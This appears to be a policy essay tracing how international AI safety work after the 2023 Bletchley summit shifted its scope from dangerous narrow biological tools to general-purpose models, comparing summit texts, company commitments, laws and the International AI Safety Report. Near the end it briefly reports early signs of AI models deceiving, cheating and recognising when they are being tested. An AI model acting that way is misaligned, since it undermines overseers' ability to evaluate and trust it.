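# How international AI safety efforts narrowed to general-purpose models after 2023

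## What was agreed in 2023 and what would count as narrowing

In November 2023 the British government gathered ministers, company executives and researchers at Bletchley Park for the first international summit on AI safety. Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union agreed on a short statement, which the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The signatories said the most serious risks came from the most capable general-purpose models and from certain narrow models with harmful capabilities. Governments and researchers have since focused most of their joint safety work on general-purpose models, especially the large language models behind chatbots. Whether that is a narrowing, and what sort, depends on what the signatories meant in 2023.

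### General-purpose, narrow and biological AI

General-purpose AI is a model or system that can perform, or be adapted to perform, a wide variety of tasks. ChatGPT, for example, can draft letters, write computer code and answer questions about chemistry. Under the definition in the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), such a model still counts as general-purpose after a developer retrains it for a narrower range of tasks.

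Narrow AI, such as a chess program, does one task or a few similar ones. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists software that ranks web search results as an example in its glossary.

AI-enabled biological tools are models trained on biological data to predict, classify or design biological molecules or organisms. The best known is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shape of a protein. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British AI regulation, lists vaccine development and cancer therapy among the fields that already benefit from such tools. It also describes them as dual-use, because the same advances lower the technical and financial barriers to misuse. An analysis cited in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) counted 1,107 tools across 76 countries, including harmless ones, and found that developers had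 released almost as many in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined.

Some of these systems don't fit clearly under narrow AI. A biological foundation model, which users can adapt to many tasks within biology, can be classed as narrow or general-purpose depending on the definition. In October 2023 *Frontier AI*, a UK government discussion paper prepared for the summit, treated AlphaFold as powerful narrow AI because it could not do as wide a variety of tasks as a language model. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* counted a later version, AlphaFold 3, as general-purpose. The classification changed partly because AlphaFold 3 handles more classes of molecule than its predecessor, and partly because the Report's definition accepts variety within a single domain, such as structural biology. "Specialised tool" is therefore a safer term than "narrow AI" for a system that is built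 for one technical domain and could do serious harm if misused.

### The summits, the institutes and the Report

The Bletchley summit was followed by others in Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and India in 2026. At Bletchley, Britain launched its AI Safety Institute, a government body for testing advanced AI. It was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and its American counterpart is now called CAISI. The countries at Bletchley also agreed to support a scientific report. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) says that Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, was commissioned to lead it. This became the International AI Safety Report, which had an interim version for Seoul, a first full edition in January 2025 and a second in February 2026. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominate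 members to its advisory panel. Staff of the UK institute and of Mila, a research centre in Montreal, run the secretariat, but Bengio and colleagues state that the writing team had full discretion over the content.

### The clause on narrow AI

The Bletchley Declaration states that particular safety risks arise at the "frontier" of AI. It defines the frontier as highly capable general-purpose models, "as well as relevant specific narrow AI that could exhibit capabilities that cause harm". The AI must also "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". The signatories were especially concerned about risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology.

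The host's preparatory papers show fairly clearly what the British drafters intended. A diagram in the UK government's discussion paper places frontier AI and "Narrow AI with dangerous capabilities (e.g. AI models for bioengineering)" within the summit's scope, and excludes low-risk narrow systems and foundation models that fall short of the frontier. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction to the event last updated on 31 October, says the scope covered both frontier AI and dangerous narrow AI because nobody could be certain how narrow or general the riskiest future systems would be, or how much risk might come from general AI using narrow AI as a tool. However, the discussion paper carries a notice that it is not government policy, and because both documents are British, they are weak evidence of how Brazil or China understood the clause.

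The Bletchley Declaration does not define narrow AI, give an example of it, or set a threshold for how much harm is enough. The signatories also did not assign anyone to decide which tools were "relevant". The phrase "match or exceed" adds to the ambiguity because it is straightforward to apply to chatbots but not to specialised tools. A biological tool may outperform every language model at one design task and be useless for everything else, and the text does not specify whether such a tool has matched "today's most advanced models".

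The word "frontier" was also used in two senses. In the British preparatory papers, frontier AI means general-purpose models only, and dangerous narrow AI is a separate item on the summit's agenda. In the Declaration, the frontier includes both. The law firm Pinsent Masons, in *Global powers sign Bletchley declaration on AI safety*, quoted the two definitions a few lines apart without noting the difference. The difference matters because the practical decisions, made a day later, used the word without specifying which sense was meant. On 2 November ten countries, the European Union and ten companies agreed on a plan for testing the next generation of models, which the UK government published as *Safety Testing* (2023). *Safety Testing* refers to "frontier AI models" throughout and never mentions narrow ones, so the plan covers narrow bioengineering models only if "frontier" has the Declaration's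 sense. The British sense seems more likely, because the companies present were known mainly for general-purpose models or for the computing behind them, although Google DeepMind had also built AlphaFold, a narrow model.

So the 2023 baseline is real but thin. One subordinate clause brought specialised tools in, and no separate promise came with it.

### Two things called narrow AI

"Narrow AI" also covers many systems unrelated to bioengineering, such as software that sorts job applications, steers a car or recommends a medical treatment. The signatories acknowledged that these systems can cause harm, but addressed them in a different paragraph of the Declaration, on AI in housing, employment, transport, health and other parts of daily life. There they welcomed the work of existing international bodies. In its introduction to the summit, the UK government had likewise assigned bias, discrimination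 and mass automation to processes already running at the OECD, the Council of Europe and elsewhere.

This division of labour drew criticism. Weeks before the summit, Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* reported calls for a scope wider than frontier AI. At the summit, according to the UK government's summary, participants disagreed about which risks to address first, and many wanted to tackle present harms at the same time as future ones. Still, the organisers were open about leaving out everyday systems, gave a reason, and heard the objections.

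A later document that omits hiring software hasn't narrowed the frontier agenda, because hiring software was never on it. Omitting bioengineering models does narrow it, because the agenda included them alongside the models the signatories feared most. A single sentence can exclude both. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), whose contributors came from 13 countries, adopted the International AI Safety Report's general-purpose scope and ruled out narrow systems "such as self-driving cars". That rule also excludes any specialised tool that isn't versatile enough to count as general-purpose, and the example of cars doesn't justify excluding them all.

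One valid reason for leaving out everyday systems is that others already oversee them. Saying the same of biological tools would need separate evidence. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes international committees on biotechnology misuse as short of funds and weak on enforcement, so it is at least doubtful that the reason applies to these tools.

### Wording, content and testing

International efforts could have narrowed in the wording of official texts, the content of reports, or what governments test. Each kind of narrowing requires different evidence and can happen without the others.

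Narrowing is easiest to check in the wording, by comparing a later definition with the 2023 clause to see whether it still includes narrow AI. The companies' commitments at Seoul, for example, define frontier AI by general-purpose models. But a definition can narrow in one respect and widen in another. If drafters drop narrow AI but stretch "general-purpose" to include AlphaFold 3, some specialised tools will still be covered. Comparing definitions therefore requires checking which actual tools each one covers.

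Content means what a report discusses, whatever its declared scope. Scope and content already differed before the summit met. The UK government's discussion paper put bioengineering models inside the summit's scope in a diagram, but left powerful narrow systems out of its analysis. Conversely, the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* excludes the risks of narrow AI from its scope, but says it draws on evidence about such systems throughout.

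Narrowing is hardest to identify in testing, because there was almost none to begin with. The UK institute was, by the UK government's account, the first in the world, so there was no established public programme of testing specialised tools to retreat from. Its first milestone, in the UK government's testing statement, was to be ready for the models due for release the following year. The question is therefore whether the institutes went on to test everything the Declaration described or only part of it. Testing here means running a model and measuring what it can do. A document-based risk assessment, in which experts judge a tool from published literature, takes fewer resources, and *From Turing to Tomorrow* relays a suggestion that governments begin with such assessments for biological tools. An institute that did this would have covered a tool without testing it, and the record should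 distinguish such assessments from tests.

### Four explanations and what each predicts

If specialised tools did drop out, there are four main possible explanations. They are set out before the evidence because almost any outcome can be made to look natural in hindsight.

The narrow scope may have been a principled choice, made by people who judged, correctly on their own terms, that general-purpose models deserved the attention. If so, there should be written reasons for it, and they should hold up when applied to specialised tools. CFG, a Brussels think tank, made an argument of this kind at the time of the summit, saying the focus on frontier AI was understandable because it has unusual qualities and can behave in unexpected ways. The explanation is weaker if the stated reasons concern only cars and hiring, or if they apply equally well to the tools left out. Rapid progress is a reason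 to watch closely, but the surge in releases of biological tools suggests that it may not be limited to chatbots, although a count of releases measures activity rather than capability.

Limited capacity is a more mundane possibility. Testing takes money and scarce experts, and according to the UK government's testing statement, governments planned to invest in it "depending on their circumstances". An institute with a small staff could reasonably start with the products of ten companies and leave a thousand biological tools for later. If so, scope should widen as resources grow, and well-funded institutes should cover more than poorly funded ones. If an institute's budget multiplied but it kept testing the same kinds of systems, that would be evidence against this explanation.

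The case for industry influence starts with the origin of the summit's vocabulary. The law firm Bristows traced much of the summit's focus to a July 2023 paper whose authors included researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Microsoft, and noted that the paper's definition of frontier AI leaves out narrow models. The UK government acknowledged that its own definition built on those of "various civil society and corporate actors". If industry influence explains the narrowing, there should be evidence such as company wording in official drafts, company staff among the drafters, or tests shaped by the access companies choose to grant. Companies need not have been trying to escape scrutiny, since a general-purpose scope puts their own flagship products under test. The 2023 text is evidence against the strongest version of this explanation, because the signatories added narrow AI to a definition whose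 corporate version had left it out.

Testing a model before release depends on the developer's cooperation, but many biological tools are open to anyone. The analysis cited in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* examined 57 leading tools in detail and found at least one open-source component in 82.5% of them. Of the tools it classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open-source. An institute could have tested at least those fully open-source tools without a company's permission.

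Finally, specialised tools may be hard to evaluate. A tester can put questions to a chatbot and have experts mark the answers. A biological tool may return a molecular structure or sequence data, and checking whether the prediction is correct can take laboratory work. Governments called even the evaluation of frontier models "a complex technical challenge" in the UK government's statement. If difficulty was the obstacle, there should be failed or abandoned attempts, such as pilot studies that stalled or methods that researchers gave up as unreliable. An absence of attempts would not prove or refute the explanation, since people do avoid work that they expect to go badly.

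All four explanations can be true together, and they may reinforce one another. Difficult tests cost more, so the same budget covers fewer of them, and if companies hand over their general-purpose models ready for testing, those models become the cheapest to test. Different explanations may also apply in different places. Principle may explain the wording of a report, while money explains an institute's choice of models. This limits what any single finding can show. For example, if the scope stays the same while budgets grow, that is evidence against limited capacity, but it is compatible with each of the other three explanations.

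## What the summit texts say, from Seoul onward

In May 2024, six months after Bletchley, Britain and South Korea hosted the second summit in Seoul. Sixteen AI companies there made voluntary promises to manage severe risks from "frontier AI", which they defined as general-purpose models and systems, with no mention of narrow AI. The full text is in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies, under the title *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). More companies had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's page for the commitments (2024).

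### Three definitions of frontier AI

The Seoul definition closely resembles one in the UK government's introduction to the Bletchley summit, first published on 25 September 2023, five weeks before the meeting. The table shows that earlier definition alongside the Bletchley clause and the Seoul wording.

| | British introduction (2023) | Bletchley Declaration (November 2023) | Seoul commitments (May 2024) |
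|---|---|---|---|
| Type of AI | "highly capable general-purpose AI models" | "highly capable general-purpose AI models, including foundation models" | "highly capable general-purpose AI models or systems" |
| Range of tasks | "can perform a wide variety of tasks" | "could perform a wide variety of tasks" | "can perform a wide variety of tasks" |
| Narrow AI | Outside the definition, but named separately in the summit's scope | "relevant specific narrow AI that could exhibit capabilities that cause harm" | Absent from the whole text |
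| Level of capability | Matches or exceeds "today's most advanced models" | Matches or exceeds "today's most advanced models" | Matches or exceeds "the most advanced models" |

The Seoul definition differs from the British one only in adding the words "or systems" and using "the" in place of "today's". It has none of the wording peculiar to the Bletchley version, including the mention of foundation models and the word "could". Removing narrow AI from the Bletchley text would not have required those other changes, so it is more likely that the drafters went back to the British wording. That would not be surprising, since Britain was a host of both summits.

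The British definition barely changed between September 2023 and May 2024, and the wider one that 28 countries signed at Bletchley looks like a one-time addition. The Seoul definition is narrower than Bletchley's but much the same as the one the British government had been using all along. This weakens one version of the claim that international efforts narrowed, in which later drafters gradually cut down a wide definition settled at Bletchley.

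The concern about dangerous narrow AI predated the Bletchley negotiations, however. In its introduction, the UK government had already placed certain narrow systems within the summit's scope, while expecting them to cause serious harm only "in a small number of cases". The Bletchley signatories then included those systems in the definition itself. At Seoul, the companies returned to the earlier British definition, but they also dropped the separate mention of dangerous narrow AI that had accompanied it.

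Narrow AI's separate place had never been very secure. Of the five objectives the British organisers set for Bletchley, three named frontier AI and none mentioned narrow AI. One of the three was to find measures that "individual organisations should take to increase frontier AI safety", which fairly describes what the companies later signed.

The wording shows which systems a promise covers, and comparing the texts can suggest where a phrase came from, but not why anyone chose it. The companies at Seoul gave no reason for leaving out narrow AI and did not address the British organisers' earlier reason for including it. The drafters may have considered biological tools and rejected them, or copied a convenient definition without noticing what it omitted. Only drafting records or participants' recollections could settle which.

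### What the companies promised

Each company agreed to publish a safety framework, a document explaining how it deals with severe risks, before the next summit in France. The central part of a framework is a set of thresholds, each marking the point at which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate precautions. Companies may define thresholds by what a model can do, by its estimated risk, or by its safeguards and the setting in which people use it. They should explain how they chose each threshold, give specific examples, and make it possible to check whether a model has crossed a threshold.

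The companies promised to assess their models before release and, where appropriate, before and during training. They also promised to say in advance how they will reduce the risks they find. Finally, they promised not to develop or release a model if they cannot keep its risk below the threshold. This last promise is the strongest in the text, although no one can enforce it.

Other promises deal with accountability and openness. Companies should assign staff and money to this work, report publicly on how they carry it out, and explain what part outsiders such as governments and academics play in judging their models. They may withhold details that would increase risk or expose sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the public benefit, but should share more with trusted bodies, including their home governments. They also affirmed existing good practices, such as having people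 attack their models to find dangerous behaviour and protecting unreleased model weights from theft.

These commitments apply only to frontier AI. If a signatory builds a model that only designs proteins, the commitments do not require the company to assess whether someone could misuse it, set a risk threshold for it, or tell the public anything about it.

AlphaFold is a harder case, and it matters in practice because Google signed the commitments. If AlphaFold is narrow AI, the commitments don't cover it. Even if AlphaFold 3 counts as general-purpose, as it did in the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, the commitments would cover it only if it matched or exceeded "the most advanced models", a standard as hard to apply to a specialised tool as it was in the Bletchley Declaration. A company could reasonably argue for excluding AlphaFold 3 under either reading.

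The words "or systems" also widen the scope. A language model connected to a biological tool could count as a frontier system, and the companies agreed to consider the context in which people use their models. The commitments can therefore indirectly cover a specialised tool when a general-purpose model operates it, but not when a trained biologist runs it directly.

Dropping the narrow-AI clause may also have made less difference than it seems, because the companies could make promises only about their own models. Sixteen companies can have built only a small part of the thousand or more biological tools in existence, so most of those tools would have been outside the commitments even with the clause. It would have mattered chiefly for large companies that build both general-purpose and narrow models, and perhaps as an example to other developers.

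### What the governments agreed at Seoul

Governments produced three texts of their own at the summit, all in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). None defines frontier AI or uses the word "narrow". The three texts still differ in scope from the companies' commitments and from one another.

The leaders of ten countries and the European Union signed the Seoul Declaration. It is mostly about AI in general and treats safety, innovation and inclusivity as related goals. It mentions frontier AI only to recognise the particular responsibility of the organisations that develop and deploy it, and to note the companies' commitments. The leaders described the Declaration as building on the work done at Bletchley, but did not say whether that included the Bletchley definition.

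The same leaders agreed on a Statement of Intent about cooperation in safety science. This is the text most relevant to government testing, and it is not limited to frontier AI. The leaders praised institutions that do research and testing "for commercially and publicly available AI systems", which on any ordinary reading includes a protein-design model that anyone can download. They also expressed an intention to share information about models, create evaluations and data sets together, and build an international network. The statement did not require the institutes to test only general-purpose models.

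Ministers from 27 countries and the European Union signed a longer statement the next day. China took part in the summit in person but did not sign, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The ministers began by calling for protection against "the full spectrum of AI risks" from current, frontier and future systems, but they wrote about severe risks almost entirely in terms of frontier AI. They recognised that a model might meaningfully help non-state actors to develop, produce, acquire or use chemical or biological weapons. They planned to work out the level at which such risks become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the summit in France.

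The ministers' description of biological risk fits specialised tools as well as chatbots, since either might help someone make a weapon. But they applied it to frontier models without defining "frontier". On one reading, dangerous biological tools were still covered. The last definition governments had agreed among themselves, at Bletchley, included some narrow AI, and 25 of the ministers' 27 countries had been represented there. No government had withdrawn that definition, and the companies' narrower one applied only to their own commitments.

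The ministers may instead have meant what the companies meant. The British press release gives this reading some support. Michelle Donelan, then the UK technology secretary, described the company and government work as parallel. Companies would set thresholds beyond which they would not release models, and countries would set thresholds for when risks become severe. It would have been odd to use different definitions for the two without saying so, so the companies' sense seems more likely, but the text is ambiguous.

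The narrowing at Seoul was clear in the companies' commitments. The governments stopped repeating the wider definition but never formally gave it up, and their work on biological weapons depended on a word they had not defined.

### Paris and New Delhi

The third summit, in Paris in February 2025, put less emphasis on safety. Its main text was the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), which the Council of the European Union circulated to delegations three days before the meeting. The signatories commended the safety work at Bletchley and Seoul and noted the voluntary commitments from those summits, but gave more space to access, jobs, energy and the public interest. They did not reopen the question of which models the safety work should cover.

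Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026), in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a collection of essays from the research organisation Carnegie India, traced this change by counting references to AI safety in each summit's main declaration. They found 15 at Bletchley, 14 at Seoul, 6 at Paris and none at New Delhi. These counts measure emphasis rather than scope, because a declaration can mention safety often and still cover few kinds of AI. The word "narrow", which bears more directly on specialised tools, occurs once in the Bletchley Declaration and nowhere in the Seoul texts or the New Delhi declaration.

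Neither the United States nor Britain signed the Paris statement. Singh and colleagues report that the British government wanted more clarity on global governance and more attention to national security. The American vice president, JD Vance, argued for more focus on AI's opportunities and warned that European regulation could hold back innovation. Neither objection was about the statement's omission of biological tools, although a text with more on national security might have covered them.

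Both countries signed the next declaration, in New Delhi in February 2026, along with China, Russia and about 90 others. *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India in Belgrade, 2026) has seven themes, including skills, energy efficiency and wider access to computing. It does not mention frontier or general-purpose AI, or include the thresholds for severe risk that ministers had planned at Seoul. Under "Secure and Trusted AI", the signatories supported voluntary measures by industry and a shared collection of testing tools and benchmarks called the Trusted AI Commons. Under the declaration, a country could add tests for biological tools to that collection, but nothing in the text encourages it to.

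The New Delhi declaration may cover specialised tools, but as something to promote. Its signatories wanted more countries to use AI in scientific research, and welcomed an international network of institutions for that purpose. Biological tools are among the best-known examples of AI in science. The Bletchley signatories had singled out biotechnology as an area of special concern, but those at New Delhi mentioned only the benefits of scientific AI.

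At New Delhi, thirteen developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and India's Sarvam AI, signed a separate set of promises that kept the word "frontier", the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) described them under the heading "A pair of safety commitments", but they are rather different from what the companies had promised at Seoul. Singh and colleagues explain that the developers agreed to publish anonymised information about how people use their systems, and to improve testing across languages and cultures that AI developers have often neglected. These are sensible aims for chatbots, but a promise about under-represented languages has little meaning for a model whose inputs and outputs are protein sequences.

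The summit agenda broadened from Seoul onward. At Seoul, leaders discussed innovation and inclusion, but the detailed work on severe risks concerned frontier AI, so the safety work stayed on general-purpose models. At Paris and New Delhi, the signatories wrote so little about severe risks that the question of which systems to cover hardly came up, and they did not exclude specialised tools again.

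The newer subjects covered in Paris and New Delhi, such as employment, public services and access to technology, largely address the everyday concerns that critics had wanted the Bletchley summit to cover. But the wider agenda did not restore the part of the original one that had been dropped. The New Delhi declaration is the latest in the series, and the next summit is due in Geneva in 2027.

### Binding rules

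Lawmakers in Europe and the United States mostly took the same approach as the summit texts. Where their definitions are more precise, they are usually harder for a biological tool to meet.

Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model must display "significant generality" and perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently. In July 2025 the European Commission issued guidelines with a rough test, under which a model counts if its developer used more than 10²³ floating-point operations to train it and it can generate text, speech, images from text or video from text. The guidelines give examples of models that don't count even above that threshold, such as ones built only to play chess or model the weather. A model that produces only protein structures would fail the test because of its type of output, however much computing power went into it. The Commission allowed for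 exceptions, so a biological model with unusually broad abilities could still qualify.

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, covers frontier models, which it defines as foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A foundation model must be trained on broad data, designed for general output, and adaptable to many distinct tasks. Most specialised tools would not be general enough to qualify, and biological tools have so far used far less computing power than the law's threshold.

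The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 defined frontier models mainly by computing power and cost, and did not require them to be general-purpose. A very large biological model could in principle have qualified, although none that existed at the time met the thresholds. Later amendments brought the act close to California's and narrowed the definition by adding California's requirement that a model be general-purpose. The aim was apparently to give companies similar rules in both states.

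## How the International AI Safety Report set its scope, edition by edition

The companies at Seoul left out narrow AI without giving reasons, but the International AI Safety Report gave reasons for doing so and revised them from one edition to the next. This makes the Report the best source for judging whether the narrowing was a principled choice.

### The mandate from Bletchley

Britain announced the project on 2 November 2023, the day after the Declaration. According to the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), the countries at Bletchley had agreed to support a report with a "narrowly defined scope", reviewing the latest research on frontier AI models. The report would summarise existing studies without producing new ones or making policy recommendations. Its focus on frontier AI would complement the wider work of the United Nations,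 the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental forum.

From the beginning, the mandate openly ruled out a survey of all AI. It may also have ruled out dangerous specialised tools, depending on which of the two senses of "frontier" the officials meant, which they again didn't specify. They presented the project as part of a commitment in the Declaration, which suggests the sense that includes some narrow AI, but the more restrictive British sense also fits the mandate.

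The project's rules, published three months later, left the scope open. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) referred to "advanced AI systems", without using the words "frontier" or "general-purpose", and asked for comprehensive treatment of whichever systems were in scope. It gave Bengio, as chair, the final decision on the scope, the writers and the wording, with the panel of government nominees advising him. On paper, then, the chair and his advisers decided to restrict the Report to general-purpose AI without being required to.

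### Three scope statements

The scope became explicit in May 2024, when the interim report appeared shortly before the Seoul summit.

| | Interim report (May 2024) | First full edition (January 2025) | Second edition (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributors | 75 experts | 96 experts | Over 100 experts |
| Subject | General-purpose AI | General-purpose AI | "Emerging risks" of general-purpose AI |
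| Narrow AI | Excluded by name | Excluded by name | Absent from the scope statement and introduction |
| Reasons for the limit | Short time, fastest progress, less-studied risks, coverage elsewhere | Fastest progress, less-studied risks, coverage elsewhere | High uncertainty, and a wish to complement other assessments |
| Biological models named as general-purpose | AlphaFold 3 | AlphaFold 3 | AlphaFold 3, Evo 2, Amplify and CellFM |

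*International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) gives the main reasons for its focus on general-purpose AI. The writers had a "limited timeframe", so they chose the kind of AI where progress had been fastest and the risks were less studied and understood. In a closing note, Bengio wrote that he was "confident that this was the right decision". He conceded that the variety of AI made any subgroup hard to define cleanly, and promised a clearer boundary in the next report, whatever its scope.

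The writers may not have realised that a general-purpose scope departed from the Bletchley mandate. Their glossary states that, for the Bletchley summit, frontier AI meant models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the most advanced ones. That definition comes from the British preparatory papers and is narrower than the one 28 countries signed. Under it, a general-purpose scope would not have conflicted with the mandate.

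The panel doesn't seem to have objected either. Under the project's rules, members could have unresolved disagreements printed in the report, and in the interim edition only one did. Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee, found the tone too negative and asked for more on human rights and on the social effects of generative AI. He did not mention specialised tools. The lack of a printed objection is weak evidence of agreement, because members could have raised objections in meetings and settled them there. Bengio thanked the panel for helping to shape the scope at the start, but the report doesn't record what its members said about narrow AI.

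In January 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* repeated the exclusion almost word for word but no longer gave the deadline as a reason, leaving only the other reasons to justify it. Narrow AI stayed out even though more than a year had passed since Bletchley and the project had 21 more contributors. That counts against limited capacity as the explanation for the Report's scope, at least in the simple version where more time would have led to broader coverage. In the same passage, the Report described the scope of any future reports as "not yet decided".

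The second edition narrowed the report's scope to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). In his foreword, Bengio wrote that this followed "extensive consultation", but he didn't say with whom. According to a footnote to the scope statement, the 2025 edition had a wider scope that also included bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright.

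None of those four subjects has much to do with biological tools. The International AI Safety Report announced that it would cover fewer kinds of risk, and biological weapons remained on the list. The interim report had already narrowed the kinds of AI covered. By 2026 that choice was so settled that the scope statement and introduction no longer mention narrow AI, even to exclude it.

In the new edition, Bengio and colleagues also quoted the Declaration's line that "particular safety risks arise at the 'frontier' of AI", but left out the definition that follows, which has a clause on narrow AI. They listed misuse, control and cybersecurity as examples of frontier risks, but omitted biotechnology, which the signatories had named next to cybersecurity. They also described the report's subject in two ways. In the scope statement, emerging risks arise at the frontier of "AI capabilities", which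 could include a specialised tool that leads its field. In the executive summary and introduction, they arise at the frontier of "general-purpose AI capabilities", which excludes such a tool. This is probably loose drafting rather than policy, but the same ambiguity weakened the 2023 texts.

These choices received little public explanation between editions. A notice about the *International AI Safety Report*, updated in July 2025, said only that the second edition would build on the first. Two shorter updates also came out that year. The second, available on an Australian government website as *Second key update* (2025), covered technical safeguards and risk management. Since February 2026 there appears to have been no further update and no public decision about the scope of a third edition.

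### How a protein model counts as general-purpose

From the interim edition onward, the International AI Safety Report has counted a model as general-purpose if it can be adapted to many tasks, even within a single field. Its scope can therefore include some biological models, all of which the everyday sense of "general-purpose" would exclude.

All three editions use AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of several classes of biological molecule, as an example. Bengio and colleagues explain that scientists can adapt models of this type to other tasks, such as predicting how proteins interact, finding where small molecules attach to them, and designing certain ring-shaped peptides. Although these problems all belong to biology, they are distinct, so AlphaFold 3 counts as general-purpose. The 2026 edition added Evo 2, a model trained on DNA from across the tree of life, for the same reason.

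A program that takes a description of a molecule and estimates its toxicity has one kind of input, one kind of output and one use. Its developers could retrain it on better data, but it would still be estimating toxicity. It fails the test and counts as narrow AI, however accurate its estimates are.

The test measures how versatile a model is, and a versatile model need not be more dangerous than a narrow one. Bengio and colleagues mention an early experiment in which researchers easily reversed the aim of a tool designed to make molecules less toxic. The reversed tool was more alarming but no more general. A general-purpose scope can therefore include a fairly harmless protein model and leave out a hazardous toxin predictor. The Bletchley signatories had instead judged narrow AI by whether it "could exhibit capabilities that cause harm".

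The boundary is also less firm than the examples suggest. The International AI Safety Report of January 2025 described general-purpose AI as not "specialised for one specific function", and the 2026 edition changed this to "one specific function or domain". Taken literally, the new wording excludes AlphaFold 3 and Evo 2, which are both specialised for biology. The 2026 edition still includes them, explaining in a note under a table of examples that models covering "diverse classes of molecules" count because they are adaptable. But the same note gives the example of models trained to predict the structure of proteins, a single class of molecule. By that reasoning, the original AlphaFold, which the British government called narrow in 2023, might count as well.

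The January 2025 definition also counts any system based on a general-purpose model as general-purpose, however narrow its task. The report describes EVEscape, a program that forecasts which variants of a virus are likely to spread, as drawing on a foundation model trained on DNA. EVEscape therefore arguably qualifies, while a program built from scratch to make the same forecasts would not.

The January 2025 *International AI Safety Report* lists AlphaFold 3 alongside GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro as an example of AI at least as capable as the most advanced general-purpose systems. The corresponding list in the interim report included only language models. The change bears on a question left open at Bletchley, where nobody had said how a specialised tool could "match or exceed" the most advanced models. AlphaFold 3 can't hold a conversation, so the comparison must have been with other models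 in its own field. This standard is unstated but sensible, and many biological foundation models could qualify as frontier AI under it.

### What the 2026 edition covers on biology

Every edition covered biological tools, whether or not its scope included them. The section on biological risks took up about two pages of the interim report, nine of the first full edition and seven of the second, which was shorter overall.

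The grounds for covering narrow tools changed between editions. The interim report openly made an exception to its focus on general-purpose systems, noting that narrow tools also affect the risk, both by existing and by being available for general-purpose systems to use. Section 2.1.4 of the 2026 edition instead gave two reasons for treating biological and chemical tools as part of the subject. Some of the tools, such as biological foundation models, are adaptable enough to meet the Report's definition of general-purpose AI. More specialised tools are relevant because general-purpose agents can now operate them, which puts them within reach of less skilled users.

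Together, these grounds cover a lot, but they don't cover a single-purpose tool used by a trained scientist, who doesn't need a chatbot to run it. Yet the report also discusses "narrower chemical and biological tools" that pose similar risks, including some that anyone can download. This goes further than its own grounds required, apparently because it could not describe the risk properly without including these tools.

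Much of section 2.1.4 covers specialised tools, including how many there are, who can obtain them, what they can design and how few have safeguards. The section reports that a biological foundation model generated a significantly modified virus, though one that infects bacteria rather than people. It also reports that technical safeguards for specialised tools tend to lag behind those for general-purpose AI.

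The opening pages of the report include very little of this. The executive summary's paragraph on biological and chemical risks covers general-purpose systems that give information and instructions, and companies that added safeguards to new models. Neither that paragraph nor the list of key developments since 2025 mentions specialised tools. In one of the forewords, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw described the subject as general-purpose systems "including language, vision and agentic models". A minister who read only these pages would learn that chatbots might help someone make a biological weapon, but would have no reason to think about protein-design software.

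The report discusses specialised tools despite its declared scope, but the scope probably influenced what went into the summary, which may be where it matters most. This is a drawback in a report meant to inform governments, since officials are more likely to read a three-page summary than a section that starts on page 64.

### The case for a general-purpose scope

The International AI Safety Report makes a stronger case for focusing on general-purpose AI than the brief reasons in its scope statements suggest. The interim report argued that general-purpose AI is harder to check before release than narrower systems, because it is difficult to define and restrict what people will use it for. Testers of a toxin predictor know what it is for, while testers of a chatbot have to consider legal advice, computer code, medical questions and many other uses. The January 2025 edition added that managing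 so many possible uses increases the potential for unintended consequences and misuse.

A general-purpose scope also suits most of the risks in the Report. The 2026 edition has eight sections on risks, including fake content, manipulation, cyberattacks, loss of human control and effects on jobs. Specialised tools clearly belong in the section on biological and chemical risks and perhaps in the one on cyberattacks, but not in most of the others, such as the one on jobs. General-purpose AI raises all eight concerns, which made it the natural choice if the Report was to focus on one kind of technology.

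Bengio has described the Report's subject in the same way elsewhere. On his website, he wrote in *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* that it deals with "current and anticipated general-purpose AI systems". In a 2025 talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he said that it covers general-purpose AI and "not like AI in general". Interviewed for Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* when the second edition came out, he described worrying new abilities, including early signs of deception, cheating and situational awareness, which is a model's ability to recognise, for example, that someone is testing it. These are problems with general-purpose models, which suggests that he sincerely thought such models deserved the attention, though it doesn't show that the Report was right to exclude other tools.

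### Testing the stated reasons

General-purpose AI has advanced quickly. In 2019, the best language model couldn't always count to ten. By the 2026 edition, leading systems had reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions. AI agents could also reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before.

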